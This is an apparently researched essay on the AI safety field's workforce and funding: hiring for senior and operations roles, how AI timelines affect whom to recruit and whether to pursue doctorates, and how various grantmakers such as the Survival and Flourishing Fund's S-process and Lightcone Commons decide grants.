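Employers filling senior operations jobs want people who have experience and also care about reducing the risks from AI. Zurek reports that the candidates are mostly either committed juniors or senior people with no particular commitment. Employers therefore have to decide how much commitment to require.

In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Chris Clay describes two candidates for a senior management job. One did a fellowship at MATS, became a researcher and rose to manage others. The other has a business degree and years of management experience at a technology company, discovered AI safety in mid-career and gave up evenings to start a local group. Clay thinks many employers would consider the first more committed because a research career happens to include a fellowship.

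A hiring manager replied that he would also choose the former researcher, but for a different reason. He could teach that person to manage, but he couldn't teach the outsider enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. A former civil servant had found the same in government, where technical people learned to lead by gradually taking on more responsibility, but adults who disliked mathematics rarely learned it. Clay said the hiring manager had changed his mind. The objection is convincing for managers who must decide which experiments to run, but much less so for a head of finance.

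The same hiring manager said he wanted people to put the team's mission first, but that his bar for commitment was low and he had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's candidates. He admitted that familiarity still matters, and guessed that his team might have rejected two or three of those four if the person reading the applications hadn't understood what made them stand out.

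Others would set a higher standard. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls dedication "critical" in field-building, because people who care deeply about AI risk are better at inspiring others to work on it. Field-builders and senior managers also make many unchecked decisions, such as which speaker to invite or which project to drop, so one who doesn't share the organisation's aims could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed.

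But employers may be testing for familiarity with the AI safety community rather than commitment. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who had tried to enter the field and seven organisation leaders or recruitment specialists. Five of the seven described screening questions that depended on such familiarity, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. An ambitious graduate could pass such a test after a few weekends of reading, while a lawyer who has worried about AI for years could fail it. It would be fairer to ask candidates what they have done or given up because of the risk, and to ask only when commitment affects the work.

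The interviews also show that a cautious hiring process can be hard on candidates. One senior candidate spent eight months going through eight stages, including two tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 had reached a point where they felt unable to continue. Three said they could afford the change themselves but knew others who could not. Employers had reasons for caution. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

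Most of the candidates had responded to an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. It includes both people who had found work and people who were still looking. The evidence shows ways hiring can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Do AI companies help or drain the field?

When an AI company hires a senior researcher from a nonprofit, the nonprofit also loses a supervisor. In the earlier example, the group of four could then supervise nine juniors instead of 12. If the researcher supervises three juniors at the company, the total number of supervised juniors doesn't change, but more of them work on what the company considers important.

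But building safeguards into a company's models has to happen at the company, and a capable safety researcher there may improve a system that hundreds of millions of people use. If the researcher turned down the job, the company might hire someone who cared less about safety. Company researchers also mentor fellows, so the rest of the field still gets some of their time.

Resolution gives two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. Its founders may find evidence that alignment is very difficult, and sounding the alarm ("We might need to yell") would be easier if they didn't work for a company that sells AI. They also think that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that if they worked there, urgent problems with current models would draw them away from longer-term work. Coefficient Giving thinks that many company employees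 could achieve more by starting their own projects, and created Project Tailwind partly to fund them. Both organisations have an interest in making these arguments because they want to recruit from the companies.

Even OpenAI says that independent work is necessary. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and argues that no single organisation can make artificial general intelligence safe. The sum is small for a company of its size, but the argument supports dividing the work between AI companies and independent researchers. The companies are the right place for work that changes their own models, but a bad place for judging whether those models are safe enough, and perhaps for developing theories that may take years to prove useful. *Have we already lost?* describes the field as having most of its talent at one company. If that is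 right, the field probably gains more if the next senior researcher works outside the companies.

### Shortages outside research

A head of operations sets up the hiring, finance and management systems that a growing organisation needs. Zurek interviewed five senior operations professionals and found that heads of operations were particularly scarce. Resolution, for example, had $160 million and nearly 30 staff but was still looking for a chief operating officer in August 2026, and asked the blog Astral Codex Ten to advertise the job. If a head of operations would let an organisation hire three more researchers, the organisation loses 24 researcher-months of work when the search takes eight months.

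Employers can't easily fill the gap by training beginners on the job. Commenters on Clay's post explained that a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time, while poor operations work can harm the whole organisation. Outside advice may help instead. Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025) records a grant of $227,000 for a programme that advises AI safety organisations on leadership and management. That is less than the cost of one additional researcher under many of the assumptions in the MATS example, so the programme could be worthwhile even if it improved only a few organisations. However, no results seem to be public.

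Governance employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge comes only from experience, as does the patience to accept partial victories and work with opponents. Yet people with this experience don't always feel welcome. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly make decisions without enough information or money.

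This is one person's account, and employers who seek political experience presumably don't share the prejudice. The UK AI Security Institute shows that mixed recruitment can work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Not every senior job there requires experience, since a 25-year-old leads the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

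Security specialists are also in demand outside AI companies. Regulators need them to judge whether a company protects its models properly, and independent research groups may need them in order to get access to those models. A nonprofit has to compete for them with banks and technology firms as well as AI companies.

Zurek also suspects a shortage of leaders, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Such a shortage would be hard to notice, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a director leaves. In most professions, leaders earn more money and prestige than specialists, but a founder in AI safety takes on much more risk and responsibility than a researcher for little additional reward. Incubators, which help people start organisations, could publish how many good founders they turn away and how many places they fail to fill. These figures would show whether the field lacks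 founders or lacks support for them.

Clay blames the training system for many of these gaps. After about 30 hours of research and conversations, he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in 2025, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He argues that because fellowships are the main way to gain experience and contacts, the field chooses people for their research ability and later asks some of them to run organisations or lobby politicians.

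A simple calculation shows how much talent this could waste. Suppose that fellowships accept the best 5% of applicants by research ability, and that research ability correlates at 0.5 with ability in government work. If both are normally distributed, the average fellow is about one standard deviation above the mean in government work, or near the 85th percentile. A programme that selected directly for ability in government work could accept only people above the 95th percentile. If the correlation were zero, the average fellow would be no better at government work than the average applicant.

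Clay's evidence that employers want other skills more than research is weaker. He cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a broader group than AI safety employers, and describes all seven of the most wanted skills as management or communication. The hiring manager objected that leadership, strategy and knowledge of government belong in neither category. He added that many people already work on training for government, while nobody knows how to train strategists well. Even so, fellowships have only begun to correct the imbalance, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says that far too few people want to do field-building.

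Other social movements might supply some senior staff, as a critic of Zurek argued. The critic gave the example of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation more than 130 years old with about four million members and chapters in every American state. The critic also suspected that AI safety organisations were happy with the people they already had. A more practical objection is that recruits from other movements would need a lot of training. Zurek had organised effective altruism groups before she moved to AI safety, and she still needed a mentor, new contacts and six months of full-time study through the Astra fellowship. An organiser from a trade union or an environmental charity would probably need at least as much. But Astra has shown that six months of study is feasible, and a union organiser with 15 years of experience would already know how to recruit volunteers, build coalitions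 and run a campaign.

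## How lead times change whom to recruit

A union organiser who needs six months of study can start useful work long before a student who needs three years of training. Lead time, the time a recruit needs before starting useful work, matters more the sooner transformative AI may arrive. It affects whom programmes should recruit and what recruits should do first.

### Which work should come early

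*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes five effects that make work more valuable at some times than at others.

- Nearsightedness favours late work. It is hard to see a distant danger clearly, so someone who spends ten years on it may learn that another danger mattered more, or that others would have solved the problem anyway.
- Course setting favours early work, because redirecting a field is worth more before it has gone far in the wrong direction.
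- Self-improvement also favours early work. People who learn a skill at the start of a career can use it for longer.
- Growth favours early work because recruits find other recruits. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join.
- Serial depth means that some work has stages that can't overlap, like the floors of a skyscraper, and so has to start early. Ord was least sure about this effect, since examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

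In 2014, Ord concluded that the field should spend the next decade mainly on setting its direction, building skills and growing, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He guessed that doing such research right away might be worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later. At the time, the median expert in a survey of 174 expected roughly human-level AI by 2040.

That decade is now over and many forecasters expect transformative AI sooner, so Ord's reasoning favours more direct research today. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem if transformative AI arrives in 2028, because it will probably resemble systems researchers can already test. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, first spent years building the effective altruism community, partly because its members could switch causes later, and then moved to AI as his timelines shortened.

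Some readers in 2014 thought Ord undervalued early research. One argued that the way to attract people who want to do research is to do interesting research, because talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Ord had accepted part of this, since he expected some early research to help with credibility, fundraising and recruitment. In a renewed discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a commenter still thought the community had invested too little in growth, though he acknowledged the decade had been a success.

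### A simple model

Suppose a recruit becomes useful after L years and stays useful until transformative AI arrives. Suppose also that the chance of arrival is the same in every year, provided AI hasn't arrived already. If the median arrival is m years away, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). Adding up this chance over all the years after L gives:

expected useful years = (m/ln 2) × 2^(−L/m)

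| Median arrival | Useful after 6 months | Useful after 3 years | Useful after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 years away | 6.7 years | 4.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 15 years away | 21.1 years | 18.8 years | 17.2 years |

If the median time until transformative AI is three years, someone who is ready in six months is worth about 1.8 times as much as someone who needs three years, but only about 1.1 times as much if the median is 15 years. Some averages look high for such short medians because AI may arrive much later than the median.

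The model leaves out differences in ability, which can easily outweigh a ratio of 1.8. It also leaves out the people a recruit later trains, and it gives every useful year the same value.

Real forecasts rarely have a constant yearly chance either. At a constant rate, Halstead's 60% chance that AI could replace software engineers by January 2030 would imply about 90% by January 2035, but he gave only 80%. Because his forecast puts more probability on late dates than a constant rate would, slower recruits would do somewhat better than in the table. Under a forecast with most of its probability in the next two years and little afterwards, anyone who can't start within those two years would do worse, but a three-year and a five-year delay could be almost equally good.

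### A doctorate or immediate work

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctoral programme, argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world. Doctoral students also lack computing power, can't see inside the most advanced models and learn late which problems AI companies consider urgent. Many see their supervisor only once a week. According to the essay, AI safety employers care more about good work than about degrees, and the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees.

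Adam Gleave disagrees in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He accepts that most roles don't need a doctorate, and that joining a good team is a faster way for an engineer to learn to run experiments. But he considers a doctorate excellent preparation for leading research, because students learn to develop their own research direction and eventually to supervise others. The field is short of senior researchers with these skills.

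Suppose someone could either start useful work in six months or do a five-year doctorate and produce nothing useful until the end. In the model, the doctorate breaks even if it makes their later work 2.8 times as valuable when the median arrival of transformative AI is three years away, 1.9 times when it is five years away, and 1.2 times when it is 15 years away. If the student does half as much useful safety research as a full-time researcher from the sixth month, the three-year figure falls to 1.9. On short timelines, a doctorate in an unrelated subject is therefore a much worse choice than one in AI safety.

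Many students can't choose an immediate job, because fellowships and employers reject most applicants. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* said that a doctorate is the easiest research funding to get for someone who doesn't already have one, and that students can attend fellowships along the way. The essay itself adds, in favour of doctorates, that a student interested in safety may take a place from someone who isn't, which increases the number of safety researchers. If the same student joined a safety organisation instead, they would probably take a job from another safety researcher.

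Students can also leave a doctorate early. The essay's author planned from the start to reassess the doctorate later, and quit after becoming unhappy and unproductive. Marius Hobbhahn started a doctorate to prepare for safety work but paused it, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A student who starts with safety research and reconsiders every year risks much less than the full five years. There seems to be no good comparison of similar people who did and didn't take doctorates, so how much a doctorate improves research ability remains a guess.

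### Students or experienced people

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) advises university group organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two to three years. It also suggests approaching professors, and pointing technically skilled students towards governance if they would need more than three years to contribute to technical research.

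One reader replied that people with little experience had often done some of the best safety work, so undergraduates might be the better choice even for results within two years. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group as a Harvard student, did MATS at Redwood Research, and took time off from college to work there. But *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* presents him as a success, so comparable students who never found a job would not appear in it.

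The same essay reports a broader survey from 2023, in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 25% put a university group among their top four influences, more than named any other programme or organisation. Most of the effects the survey captured dated from 2020 to 2022, so some students must have moved into the field, or close to it, within three years. However, students who needed longer had less chance of being in the sample. Some respondents also came through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and Coefficient Giving funds university groups.

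A student group also takes up its organisers' time. One commenter on the guide regretted much of the time spent starting a college club because direct work had achieved more. The guide advises organisers against giving up full-time research for the group, since their own careers have often been a group's most valuable result.

In the model, if the median arrival is three years away, each additional researcher who needs three years of preparation contributes 2.2 useful years. An organiser who gives up research to recruit therefore breaks even by adding one such researcher every 2.2 years. With a median of 15 years, one every 19 years is enough. This assumes that the recruits would not otherwise have entered the field, are as good at research as the organiser, and can find a job and a supervisor. A group that produces many applicants for the same few fellowships may fall short even on long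 timelines.

Experienced people don't start immediately either. 80,000 Hours recommends moving into AI risk work over about three months through a short course, many applications, conversations with employers and a project to show them. But one senior candidate in the interviews described earlier spent eight months in a single hiring process. With a three-year median timeline, an eight-month delay removes 14% of a recruit's expected useful time. An employer with short timelines can therefore gain a lot by deciding faster.

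Like Delaney, Todd thinks students should plan for transformative AI to arrive later than established professionals should. In 80,000 Hours' May 2026 interview, he suggested that someone who spends ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the median forecast is three years, there is only a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than ten, so a tenfold gain barely makes up for the risk of being too late. If the median is five years, that chance is 25%, and the same gain makes the slow route worth 2.5 times as much as starting at once.

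Donors still fund programmes for students. Kairos raised $50 million in 2026 for its talent programmes, which include support for university groups, a large research training programme and a residency for people who don't want to be researchers. Recruiters could apply the guide's two-to-three-year test to each person, since a gifted undergraduate may be ready before a professor who has to finish other projects.

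### A new organisation or an existing one

Someone who could start an organisation must choose between doing so and taking a job at an established one. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many people now being hired at organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring in new talent. If one person spends a year persuading an equally able friend to spend a whole career on AI safety, the field gains far more than a year of work.

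The argument is weaker if timelines are short, because the friend may work in the field for only a few years. The new organisation also needs money, staff and a reputation before it can recruit anyone. The essay's author works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team and wants more projects to fund, but presumably also knows which good ideas have no founder.

An established organisation can put a new employee to work much sooner than a new one can. 80,000 Hours reports that METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years, which is too long if the median timeline is three years. A strong researcher could help METR complete more of them without having to set anything up.

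Founding an organisation can be quick. Resolution had nearly 30 staff within a few months of its launch, because its founders were well known and brought colleagues with them. A first-time founder who has to find a team and a funder will usually need more time. On short timelines, founding makes most sense for people who already have colleagues ready to join and for work that no existing organisation would take on.

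### If AI takes over junior work

Automation could end a recruit's usefulness well before transformative AI arrives. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. MATS told a reader that AI companies still want people who run experiments quickly, but increasingly want them to have excellent research taste too.

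The evidence is mostly employers' observations of their own teams. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and experienced engineers seemed to get more from AI tools. This supports the prediction, but it doesn't show that employers have hired fewer juniors because of AI. A shortage of supervisors would also limit junior vacancies, even without automation.

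Todd gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least for a while. Radiologists in the United States remain in demand although AI reads images well, because they spend only about a third of their time on image analysis. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and teller employment rose for 20 years until customers moved online. Similarly, a junior researcher who gets twice as much done with AI might become worth hiring at an organisation that could not justify the cost before.

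If AI helps junior AI safety researchers solve problems they would otherwise take to a senior researcher, each senior researcher can guide more of them. But if AI agents' work takes as much checking as juniors' work, agents and juniors will compete for the same few hours of supervision, and senior researchers may choose the agents because they are faster and cheaper.

Employers could test the prediction by publishing how many juniors they hire and how many each senior researcher supervises. The evidence would count against the prediction if both numbers rose in the teams that used agents most, and would support it if junior hiring fell even where budgets and supervision time grew. In the June 2026 count, 6% of vacancies were open to early-career applicants. One count can't show a trend, but somebody could repeat it every year.

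If the prediction is right, training people in judgement may be worth the extra time. Suppose the median time until AI replaces people who run experiments is three years, and the median for people who choose the experiments is five. Someone ready to run experiments in six months would have 3.9 expected useful years, while someone who spends three years learning to choose them would have 4.8. But if AI replaces both at the same time, with a median of three years, the person who trains for three years would have only 2.2. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 projections for research taste leave little time between the two replacements, since they predict an AI that matches the best human researchers in the second half of 2027.

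### Planning when the date is uncertain

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive strengthens the case for slow work. Suppose a recruiter thinks a three-year median and a 15-year median are equally plausible. Averaged over both forecasts, someone ready in six months has 12.5 expected useful years, and someone who needs three years has 10.5. The faster recruit is worth only 1.2 times as much as the slower one, because most of the expected useful years come from the later forecast. If each useful year under the three-year forecast does five times as much good, the ratio rises to about 1.4, well below the 1.8 under the three-year forecast alone.

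Ord makes a similar case for field-building, doctorates and new organisations in *Broad Timelines*. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 and which more than 10,000 people have joined, pledging part of their income to charity. Another is AI governance, which was hardly a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Both are famous successes, so they show how much slow projects can achieve but not how often they do. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord estimated that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. In the model, the loss is a fifth if the median time to transformative AI is about 15 years, half if it is five years, and nearly 70% if it is three. Ord argues that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of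 the alternatives would still be worthwhile, but few people have an option that good.

People can also lose a lot by rushing. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* cites an early 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo, which gave a 19% chance that AI would become able to do 99% of remote jobs in 2025, 19% for 2026 and 12% for 2027. By that forecast, a student considering a three-year course in January 2025 had about an even chance of finishing too late. By November 2026 AI had not reached that level. On the same numbers, the chance that it would do so before the course ended had fallen to about 19% (12/62), though newer evidence of fast progress would raise it. A student who turned down the course would have finished most of it by then if they had enrolled.

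That doesn't make the original choice a mistake, since a plan for an event with a 50% chance will often be unnecessary. Ord told Wiblin that people who fear feeling like a "chump" confuse regret with a bad decision. He was defending slow projects, but the point applies equally to someone who gave up a degree for a job that seemed urgent.

A permanent loss of ability is more serious than regret. Suppose skipping three years of training lets someone start after six months but makes all their later work 30% less valuable. In the model, skipping the training is worthwhile only if the median arrival date is less than about five years away. Recruiters should be especially careful because the field gets much of the benefit if AI comes early, while the recruit bears most of the loss if it comes late. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation admits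 that its new strategy is a bet that might fail. Career advisers should be just as open with the people they advise.

People can make many career moves easier to undo. A student can take a leave of absence, as Kaufman did, and a professor can spend a sabbatical with a safety group before deciding whether to give up tenure. Todd thinks people who plan for early arrival can usually find something else to do if it comes later, provided they haven't cut off too many other options. Even the university guide tells organisers to train successors and write down how the group works, partly because timelines may be longer than the organisers think and a group is much easier to hand over than to restart.

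## How grants are decided

People often have to wait for a grant before they can leave a job for AI safety or start an organisation. In 2026 BlueDot Impact took five days on average to decide on its smallest grants, while applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round waited more than five months after the deadline. The decision-maker also varies by funder and may be salaried staff, a group of outside evaluators or one person with a budget.

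### Staff-led grants and advice to wealthy donors

Coefficient Giving's staff find most projects through their own research rather than through applications. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and the 189 that its main AI fund listed for 2025 averaged $1.7 million. Grants this large can justify weeks of checking. Staff can also decide quickly on someone with an outstanding reputation, as when they approved Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. But they may not consider a good candidate they have never heard of.

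Open calls reduce that problem. Coefficient promises to decide within three months on applications to its calls for training programmes and events. Project Tailwind, its call for founders, has no deadline. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the first stage, so Coefficient can drop a failing organisation before spending much on it. But calls can also be slow. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for safety research in May 2026 and had not announced any winners by November.

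Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors. Those who give at least $1 million a year can get a personal strategy and a list of recommended grants, and they make the final decision. Donors who give more than $100,000 can instead join one of its private funds, where Longview's staff choose the grants. A fund that already holds the money can respond to an urgent request within days. Longview sends reports on these funds only to their donors, which it says lets it support confidential and riskier projects. For everyone else, it ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which collected $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 and made six grants. Longview is now closing that fund.

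Donors to a pooled fund have to judge the staff, because they don't choose the grants. One commenter on Longview's post endorsed its AI fund but feared that its fund for digital minds would pay for unfocused work. In reply, the manager of that fund agreed with the commenter's aim but disagreed about how to reach it. Outsiders can't settle such an argument without seeing the reports.

### Small grants and single decision-makers

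The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many to individuals, but made only 20 in 2025. When it closed, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to answer within six to eight weeks, though it warns on its application form that decisions may take longer.

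BlueDot Impact is much faster. Its rapid grants go up to $20,000, and the application form takes about 15 minutes. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000. Investigating a grant of that size thoroughly would make little sense, since ten hours of work at $100 an hour would add a third to the cost. BlueDot also pays people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. These career grants average about $59,000, and a decision takes 12 days on average. Mistakes matter more with career grants, because someone who turns out to be unsuited to the work may already have left a good job.

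Other donors give a budget to one person, called a regrantor, who makes grants without asking anyone else. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, pioneered this approach and considered it very promising for finding new people. Manifund began its own programme with about $2 million for six months. Applicants post proposals on its public website, any regrantor or donor can fund them, and the money can arrive within days. Grants go up to $500,000. Anyone can read the proposals and criticise the decisions, but this makes the platform poorly suited to confidential work. Because only one regrantor has to approve a grant, mistakes can also go through without a second person checking for them.

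The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also depends largely on one person, but works mostly in private. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023. The fund has about one full-time employee and no open application, and has made more than 150 grants. Trace, Manifund's grants database, attributes $47 million to the fund but itemises only 9% of that sum, so outsiders can't tell whether Zhang's speed has led to worse choices.

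### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks about a dozen people to evaluate applications, and uses software to turn their opinions into grants. The "S" stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. For each applicant, an evaluator enters a marginal utility function, which states how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount.
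2. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their functions.
3. The funder enters a similar function for each evaluator, which states how the value of following that evaluator's advice falls as the evaluator controls more money.
4. The software simulates many ways of dividing the money between evaluators and calculates the grants.
5. The funder can adjust the result.

Evaluators who like the same applicant also need a rule for sharing the cost. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives a rule for a new platform built on the same basic process. Two evaluators split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount they both want the applicant to have. If one wants the applicant to have more, that evaluator pays the rest.

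Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $70,000 to give to three applicants, X, Y and Z. Ana scores the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6, and sees no value in funding Z. Ben scores the first dollar to Z at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6, and sees no value in funding X. Each score above zero falls by 1 for every $10,000 the applicant receives from either evaluator.

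Ana gives her first $40,000 to X, which lowers X's score from 10 to 6, level with Y's. Ben does the same with Z. Each has $30,000 left and divides it so that the scores of their two chosen applicants stay equal as they fall. Because they share the cost of Y, each gives $20,000 to their favourite and $10,000 to Y. When the money runs out, X has $60,000, Y has $20,000 and Z has $60,000, and the next dollar to any of them scores 4 with everyone who supports that applicant.

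| Applicant | From Ana | From Ben | Total | If one evaluator used their average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $52,000 |
| Y | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Z | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $52,000 |

The last column shows the grants if the software averaged the two sets of scores and divided the whole $140,000 on that basis. Y, which both evaluators quite like, would get almost twice as much. The grants also depend on how much the funder trusts each evaluator. If the funder moved $30,000 of Ben's budget to Ana, X would get $70,000, Y $30,000 and Z $40,000.

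Ben can't stop the grant to X, and the fund designed the process that way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the fund generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. An evaluator who objects can ask the fund to mark the grant as controversial.

The fund gives some weight to the average through an imaginary evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which accounted for about 10% of the money in 2025 and about 16% in 2026. The choice of method made a large difference to some applicants in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got a recommendation of $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track, one of the fund's three groups of evaluators. It got nothing from the average. FAR.AI got $919,000, including $676,000 from the average.

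Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much money they can use. If Z persuaded Ben that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, Z's score would fall half as fast, and Ben would give it his whole $70,000. Ana would then have to pay for Y alone. X would end up with $55,000 and Y with $15,000, although neither had changed.

The software's output isn't final either. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million, but it recommended $31 million. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted that it had "created confusion and uncertainty" and that the company had not put forward some grants that evaluators had recommended. The fund asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. In October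 it withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements.

### Speculation grants

The fund gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to fund applicants who can't wait for a full round. A speculator can approve a grant alone, in as little as a week, although the fund sets no time limit. These grants also help filter applications for the main round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one, though an evaluator can admit an application without one.

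A speculation grant counts as an advance on the main round. If an applicant has already received $Y and the evaluators later recommend $Z, the fund pays a further

max(0, Z − Y)

If the evaluators recommend less than the applicant already has, the applicant keeps the difference.

The evaluators' opinion also affects the speculator's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it to an institute. In the next round, the evaluators judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best. If Alice is also an evaluator, the software ignores her scores. Tallinn decides how much money to put back into speculators' budgets, and in the example he puts back three times the total value of their grants. Alice gets 3 × $33,000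 = $99,000 back and can now grant $249,000. Speculators can still support projects they expect the evaluators to dislike, but they get less to spend next time if their grants score badly.

The fund's results give a rough measure of how much the quick decisions overspent. In 2024 it paid the recommended organisations $4.8 million in speculation grants, and 18% of that exceeded what the evaluators later recommended. In 2025 the figure was 9% of $6.7 million. These percentages probably understate the disagreement, because they leave out grants to organisations that the evaluators recommended giving nothing. The evaluators may also be wrong, and some of them are speculators too.

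### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, opened a similar process to other donors in July 2026 through a platform called Lightcone Commons. Anyone who gives $100,000 or more a year can join. Donors see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit any money, and they can rely on evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours if they have their own trusted evaluator, about ten hours to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 to pick projects directly. At the end of a round, donors finalize their decisions and have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who misses the deadline.

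The platform drops several of the older fund's rules:

- Applicants don't need a speculation grant for equal consideration.
- Evaluators can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their expertise.
- There are no separate tracks.
- The software no longer favours matching pledges, which are promises to pay only if other donors give too. One commenter welcomed this because many of those other donors would have given anyway.

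Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their advice, and the platform charges another 3%. At these rates, a $45 million round would pay 15 evaluators an average of $60,000 each. If each spent 50 hours, roughly the minimum Habryka suggests for a newcomer, there would be one hour of evaluation for every $60,000 granted. Some funders pay lower fees, and many evaluators probably work longer. But evaluators earn more by attracting donors, which doesn't always require being right, and they earn nothing for advising a donor to keep the money.

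Habryka originally expected $15–25 million for the first round, but the platform now expects about $45 million. It had planned to announce recommendations around 23 October but had published no results by 1 November. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, said the funders had decided to give it $275,000. The second round closes in mid-December.

The original plan was four rounds a year. When a reader complained that applicants might wait up to five months, Habryka replied that the average wait would be about two months, and monthly rounds could later cut this to two or three weeks. The platform now aims for a round every month. Donors can also appoint "direct grantors", who make grants on their own between rounds. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget.

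### Speed, independence and failure

The table uses the funders' own figures where they publish them.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | $12,000 to $160 million | Within three months on open calls |
| Longview's funds | Staff | About $250,000 on average in its public fund | Days, if urgent |
| Transformative AI Fund | One full-time head, with advisers | Usually $10,000–150,000 | Six to eight weeks or longer |
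| BlueDot rapid grants | Staff | Up to $20,000 | Five days on average |
| Manifund regrants | One regrantor | Up to $500,000 | Days |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Mainly its founder | About $100,000 on average for its 2026 grants through Manifund | Not published |
| Speculation grants | One speculator | $10,000–520,000 in the 2025 results | From one week |
| S-process | Evaluators and funders | $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 | More than five months in 2026 |
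| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and funders | No list published yet | About two months |

The fastest grant mechanisms either let one person decide or keep grants small. A funder can also make a large grant quickly, but only if it already has the money and doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

There are fewer independent judges than funding mechanisms, because some people evaluate for more than one. At least five of the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons also appeared on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of speculators. One of the five, Habryka, also chooses most of the platform's evaluators. Mowshowitz, who had been an evaluator for the older fund four times, is now an evaluator for both, and in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he calls the platform a complement to the fund. Several funders may therefore reject an applicant who fails to impress these people. Regrantors with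 other backgrounds, or staff at an unconnected foundation, would add more independent judgment than another round with the same evaluators.

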